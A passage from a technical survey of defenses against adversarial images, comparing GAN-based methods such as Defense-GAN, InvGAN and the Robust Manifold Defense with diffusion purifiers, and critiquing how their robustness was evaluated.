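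Santhanam and Grnarova compared Cowboy with the ordinary search, using 5,000 steps for both. Each cell shows Cowboy's accuracy on attacked images, with the difference from Defense-GAN in percentage points:

| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 78% (+4) | 44% (+1) | 53% (+11) | 72% (+5) |
| PGD | 81% (+7) | 48% (0) | 53% (+6) | 60% (+2) |
| BIM | 15% (+3) | 13% (+2) | 47% (+9) | 49% (0) |
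| MIM | 45% (+13) | 32% (+5) | 43% (+8) | 48% (+4) |
| VAM | 43% (+9) | 34% (+2) | 56% (+11) | 76% (+6) |

The discriminator never lowered accuracy, and it helped most on CIFAR-10, where low pixel error predicts the class poorly. However, accuracy on MNIST with the discriminator was 81% under PGD and only 15% under BIM, a nearly identical attack. Defense-GAN had almost the same gap, so the discriminator did not cause or close it.

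All five attacks targeted the classifier alone, not the search or the discriminator. An attacker who knew about Cowboy could search the generator's range as in Evaluation A and add −log D(G(z)) to the objective, which would favor misclassified images that the discriminator also scores as real. The discriminator is an ordinary network, so its gradient is easy to compute.

### Starting the search with an encoder

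InvGAN, the method of Lin and colleagues, trains an encoder to estimate an image's latent code, then runs gradient descent from that estimate, with no random restarts.

Training uses only generated images. For each random code z, the encoder receives G(z) and returns an estimate ẑ = I(G(z)). Three losses measure how good the estimate is:

- **Latent code recovery:** ‖z − ẑ‖, the distance between the original code and the estimate.
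- **Semantic consistency:** max(‖G(z) − G(ẑ)‖, τ), the distance between the two images, with a floor at τ.
- **Adversarial loss:** a new discriminator learns to tell G(z) from G(ẑ), and the encoder learns to make that harder.

The second loss has a weight of 100, and the others each have a weight of 1. Because of the floor, bringing the images closer than τ does not reduce this loss any further. The adversarial loss can then push the encoder toward a sharp image, even if a blurred one would have a slightly smaller pixel error.

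Lin and colleagues prove that an encoder that works on its training codes will also work on new random codes with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of training codes grows. The proof relies on finding a training code close to each new one. Two random codes of 128 numbers are typically about 16 apart, so having a training code near every new one would require an astronomical number of them. The theorem also does not cover images outside the generator's range, which include most real photographs and attacked images.

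They tested InvGAN with 1,000 search steps. Each cell shows its accuracy and the difference from Defense-GAN:

| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% (+1) | 88% (+7) | 66% (+22) | 93% (+4) |
| FGSM on the classifier alone | 78% (−5) | 28% (−6) | 60% (+17) | 90% (+2) |
| Carlini-Wagner on the classifier alone | 99% (+3) | 87% (+7) | 58% (+14) | 92% (+4) |
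| Encoder stand-in | 92% (0) | 49% (−5) | 61% (+17) | 90% (+1) |
| BPDA | 87% (+8) | 71% (+12) | not reported | not reported |

InvGAN had higher clean accuracy than Defense-GAN on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, its gains under attack were smaller than its gain on clean images, so they probably came from better reconstructions. The BPDA results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are better evidence of robustness. On Fashion-MNIST, BPDA lowered accuracy by 17 points for InvGAN and 22 for Defense-GAN.

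InvGAN classified only 28% of Fashion-MNIST images correctly under FGSM, but its feature-based detector separated attacked from clean images with an AUC of 0.99. The detector was much weaker against the encoder attack on photographs, with AUCs of 0.55 on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CelebA, although that attack did little damage there.

Although 200 search steps hadn't improved the encoder's accuracy on CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues kept the search because it protects against common end-to-end attacks. The search obstructs gradients, whereas an attacker can easily differentiate the encoder. Athalye and colleagues had criticized Defense-GAN because its apparent robustness came from the same kind of obstruction.

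The encoder may even make InvGAN easier to attack with adversarial images from the generator's range. Evaluation A failed because Defense-GAN's search was inexact, but Lin and colleagues say their encoder inverts generated images almost perfectly. If so, an adversarial image from the range should pass through nearly unchanged. Their encoder-based attack doesn't test this, because it doesn't search the range.

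### Training on pairs of generated images

Jalal and colleagues stopped projecting images at test time. Their Robust Manifold Defense uses the generator only to train the classifier, by adapting the overpowered attack, which looks for two similar generated images with different labels. The training objective is

minimize over θ: μ · M(θ) + (1 − μ) · average of ℒ(y, C(x))

where θ stands for the classifier's weights and M(θ) is the result of the attack:

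M(θ) = maximum over z and z′ of ℒ(C(G(z)), C(G(z′))), subject to ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ 2η + 2ε

The loss ℒ measures the difference between two outputs in M(θ) and the output's distance from the correct label y in the second term. The constant μ balances the two terms. The largest distance from a real image to the generator's range is η, and the perturbation budget is ε.

The triangle inequality again gives the limit. This limit is ε larger than in the original overpowered attack because, without a rejection test, the attacked image can be up to η + ε from the generator's range instead of η.

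Jalal and colleagues argue that protecting all such pairs is enough to protect real images. However, the triangle inequality only limits the distances between images, and the classifier could still label nearby images differently. Without projection, the classifier receives the attacked image, which usually lies outside the generator's range. It could mislabel that image even if it labeled every nearby generated image correctly.

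In practice, they combined the method with ordinary adversarial training. They first trained an MNIST classifier by Mądry and colleagues' method for 200 epochs (passes through the training data), with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5. They then repeated two steps about ten times:

1. Find 50 pairs of generated digits with the overpowered attack, and take one gradient step to make the classifier's outputs on each pair more similar.
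2. Train on PGD examples for another five epochs.

The digits came from the decoder of a variational autoencoder, not a GAN. Using too many pairs made the classifier overfit to flaws in the generated images, sometimes until it did no better than guessing.

The resulting classifier scored 96.26% under 40-step PGD at an ℓ2 distance of 1.5, compared with 91.88% for TRADES. These are the results for 100 PGD steps:

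| Training method | Distance 1.5 | Distance 2.5 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 89.87% | 75.90% | 14.0 points |
| TRADES | 91.82% | 68.86% | 23.0 points |
| Robust Manifold Defense | 96.25% | 95.16% | 1.1 points |

About 500 pairs and ten gradient steps produced this improvement. Jalal and colleagues suggest that the pairs moved the classifier out of a local minimum and that adversarial training then brought it to a better one. The additional 50 epochs of PGD training could also have contributed. Replacing the pairs with random changes to the weights would help separate the two effects.

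All three classifiers trained with a budget of 1.5, yet the Robust Manifold Defense lost only about one point of accuracy when the budget rose to 2.5. This is suspicious because Athalye and colleagues count it as a sign of failed gradients when a larger budget doesn't help the attacker. Accuracy also barely changed when the attack went from 40 to 100 steps, but that doesn't rule out failed gradients, since an attack stuck in a region without useful gradients would also stop improving.

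Other results suggest that stronger attacks might lower these figures. Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2023), in *A Linearly Convergent GAN Inversion-based Algorithm for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, list 69.2% accuracy for an MNIST classifier adversarially trained on ℓ2 attacks, at a distance of 2.0. Jalal and colleagues measured 75.9% for a similar kind of classifier, even at the larger distance of 2.5. The two classifiers may differ, but a weaker attack by Jalal and colleagues would also explain their higher figure. One could test the Robust Manifold Defense further by running it on images that had fooled Mądry and colleagues' classifier, or by using an attack that needs no gradients.

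Jalal and colleagues trained a gender classifier for CelebA faces in a similar way. The share of pairs with different labels fell from 57% to 22%, and the average divergence between the two outputs fell from 2.47 to 0.08, about what a drop in one class's probability from 60% to 40% would produce. The classifier had therefore become less certain about ambiguous faces, at least under the attack it had trained on.

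### Separating the image from the attack

To keep the search from reproducing the attacker's change, Thaker and colleagues give the attack its own term. They assume that an attacked image x′ has the form

x′ ≈ G(z) + Bc

where each column of the matrix B is an attack calculated on a training image, and the vector c says how much of each column to use. They then minimize

‖x′ − G(z) − Bc‖² + λ · (sum of the lengths of the blocks of c)

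Each block of c contains the coefficients for one image class and one type of attack. The penalty favors solutions that use only a few blocks. The method starts from the code found by Defense-GAN and alternates between updating z and c. It then classifies G(z) and identifies the type of attack from the block that best fits the remaining difference.

For the version without the penalty (λ = 0), they prove that the search approaches an exact solution (z*, c*), with the squared distance shrinking by at least a constant factor at every step. The proof has four main assumptions:

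- **Smooth activations.** The generator's activation function is twice differentiable. This excludes ReLU, which is common in generators.
- **An exact fit.** Some z* and c* satisfy x′ = G(z*) + Bc* exactly.
- **A local error bound.** At every step, the squared length of the gradient is at least μ² times the squared distance to the solution, for some μ > 0.
- **Suitable curvature and step size.** If ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian and −κ the smallest, μ must be roughly larger than √(ρκ), and the step size must lie in a range that depends on all three.

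The third assumption removes the main difficulty of the search, because it rules out paths that end at the wrong local minimum. The parabola G(z) = (z, z²) can violate it even without an attack. For the input G(2) = (2, 4), the error is lowest at z = 2 but also has a local minimum at z = −1.707. The gradient is zero there although the solution is 3.7 away, so no positive μ satisfies the assumption. A search with small steps that starts below −0.293 ends at that local minimum.

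Thaker and colleagues show that the error bound holds for certain generators with nearly random weights, outside a few small regions. They also check it on some small one-layer networks with non-random weights. They conjecture that it holds for real generators, partly because searches for latent codes often work in practice.

Even an exact fit may not recover the clean image. The MNIST experiment used attacks on 200 training images for each of ten classes and three attack types, so B has 6,000 columns for only 784 pixels. Many combinations of digit and attack could therefore add up to the same input. The penalty helps choose between them, but when it is included, the theorem covers only the value of the objective, not the codes.

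They used PGD attacks under three norms and obtained these accuracies:

| Attack norm | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 75% | 63% | 76% |
| ℓ2 | 90% | 68% | 87% |
| ℓ1 | 88% | 68% | 71% |

Clean accuracy on MNIST fell from 99% without the defense to 94% with it. The CIFAR-10 results cover only 100 images, but the accuracies are far above the 44% that Lin and colleagues measured for Defense-GAN on clean photographs. Thaker and colleagues used StyleGAN-XL, a much stronger generator that also receives a class label. Their search usually ended at an image of the correct class even when it started from a different class. Weaker generators may therefore have caused much of Defense-GAN's trouble with photographs.

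The attacks were of the same types that the defender had stored in B, and they again targeted only the classifier. Thaker and colleagues write that their main goal is to identify attacks, not to build a better defense. An on-range adversarial image would be a particular problem for their method because it fits the model perfectly with c = 0, so the method could classify it as if it were clean.

### Diffusion models in place of GANs

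Most recent purifiers use diffusion models. They add noise meant to drown out the attacker's change, then try to remove both, and they don't have to search for a latent code. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *MANI-Pure* that GAN-based methods such as Defense-GAN were held back by limited image quality and vulnerability to adaptive attacks. They credit diffusion models with more stable training and better reconstructions.

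Speed is also less of an obstacle than it was. Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025) report in *DBLP* that their diffusion purifier takes about 0.2 seconds per image, whereas Defense-GAN took 0.68 seconds to reconstruct one small digit on a 2015 processor.

Diffusion purifiers face a tradeoff similar to Defense-GAN's choice of search length. Too little noise leaves the attack in place, while too much can turn the image into another class. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) add more noise than usual in *NADD*, then pull the result back towards the input. They aim for a purified image x̂ that satisfies

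κ_min < ‖x̂ − x‖ < κ_max

where x is the image the purifier received. The upper limit preserves the content, and the lower one discourages the model from copying the attack. They also stop pulling before the last denoising steps. When they didn't, robust accuracy fell almost to zero because the model rebuilt the attacker's change. Samangouei and colleagues had seen a much milder version of this effect in long searches.

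The next table compares results on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. DiffPure is a widely used diffusion purifier from 2022, and it appears in both papers:

| Attack | NADD (Nguyen and colleagues) | DiffPure (Nguyen and colleagues) | DiffPure (*MANI-Pure*) | MANI-Pure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 90.1% | 86.5% | 94.1% |
| PGD with EOT | 59.5% | 46.8% | 85.6% | 91.0% |
| AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks | 71.1% | 63.1% | 85.4% | 92.2% |
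| BPDA with EOT | 85.2% | 81.5% | 85.0% | 88.7% |

DiffPure's accuracy under PGD is 47% in Nguyen and colleagues' paper and 86% in *MANI-Pure*, by Huang and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues took the DiffPure figures from earlier work and ran PGD on their own defense for 200 steps, averaging over 20 random runs. Huang and colleagues used 10 steps and 10 runs. The classifiers also differed, but the one in *MANI-Pure* had only 2% accuracy under PGD without a purifier, so it wasn't robust by itself. The shorter attack probably explains much of the difference, and a longer one might also lower MANI-Pure's 91%.

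NADD's accuracy ranges from 60% to 85% depending on the attack. Its lowest figure is still below what adversarial training achieves on CIFAR-10. Nguyen and colleagues list an adversarially trained network of the same size that scored 66% under PGD and 63% under AutoAttack.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they report a record 44.2% under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255, compared with 39.1% for the best adversarially trained network they list. But on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack gave NADD a score almost 12 points higher than PGD did, so the ImageNet figure could also be too high.

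### Why BPDA works poorly on diffusion purifiers

The identity function is a poor stand-in for diffusion purifiers because they alter the structure of even clean images. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, from July 2026, also tests a closer stand-in, a fast diffusion purifier that takes only three denoising steps. The attacker differentiates through this stand-in, averages over five random runs, and submits the resulting image to other purifiers without any access to them. All attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The table shows how often they succeeded:

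| Target | BPDA with the identity | Gradients through a three-step purifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 82% | 96% |
| JPEG compression | 54% | 82% |
| DiffPure | 16% | 64% |
| SSNI, a 2025 diffusion purifier | 64% | 91% |

The better stand-in quadrupled the attack's success rate against DiffPure. Chen and colleagues had attacked Defense-GAN in a similar way, differentiating through a few real search steps instead of using the identity. A defender who tests a diffusion purifier only with identity-based BPDA is therefore likely to overestimate its robustness.

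The July study also lists Defense-GAN among twenty purifiers but doesn't include it in the experiments. *MANI-Pure* and *DBLP* mention it only as an early example of purification. Defense-GAN's weaknesses remain relevant because some newer defenses repeat them. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) reports higher white-box accuracy partly because its preprocessing overwrites data in memory, which blocks gradients from reaching the attacker. An attacker can rewrite the same calculation without the overwriting.

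Testing is uneven too. *Keep It Real* (2025) criticizes the evaluation of an improved purifier for using only the attack that had broken an earlier one. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) still uses identity-based BPDA for its adaptive tests, and leaves out a competing purifier because that purifier takes too much computation to run.

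*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) uses a more demanding test for purifiers that clean images of web pages for AI agents. The attack differentiates exactly through every denoising step and averages over the purifier's random noise. The study checks for masked gradients by raising the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 128/255, and checks for convergence by extending the attack to 180 steps and adding another restart on 20 pages. The longer attack lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and another's by 15.
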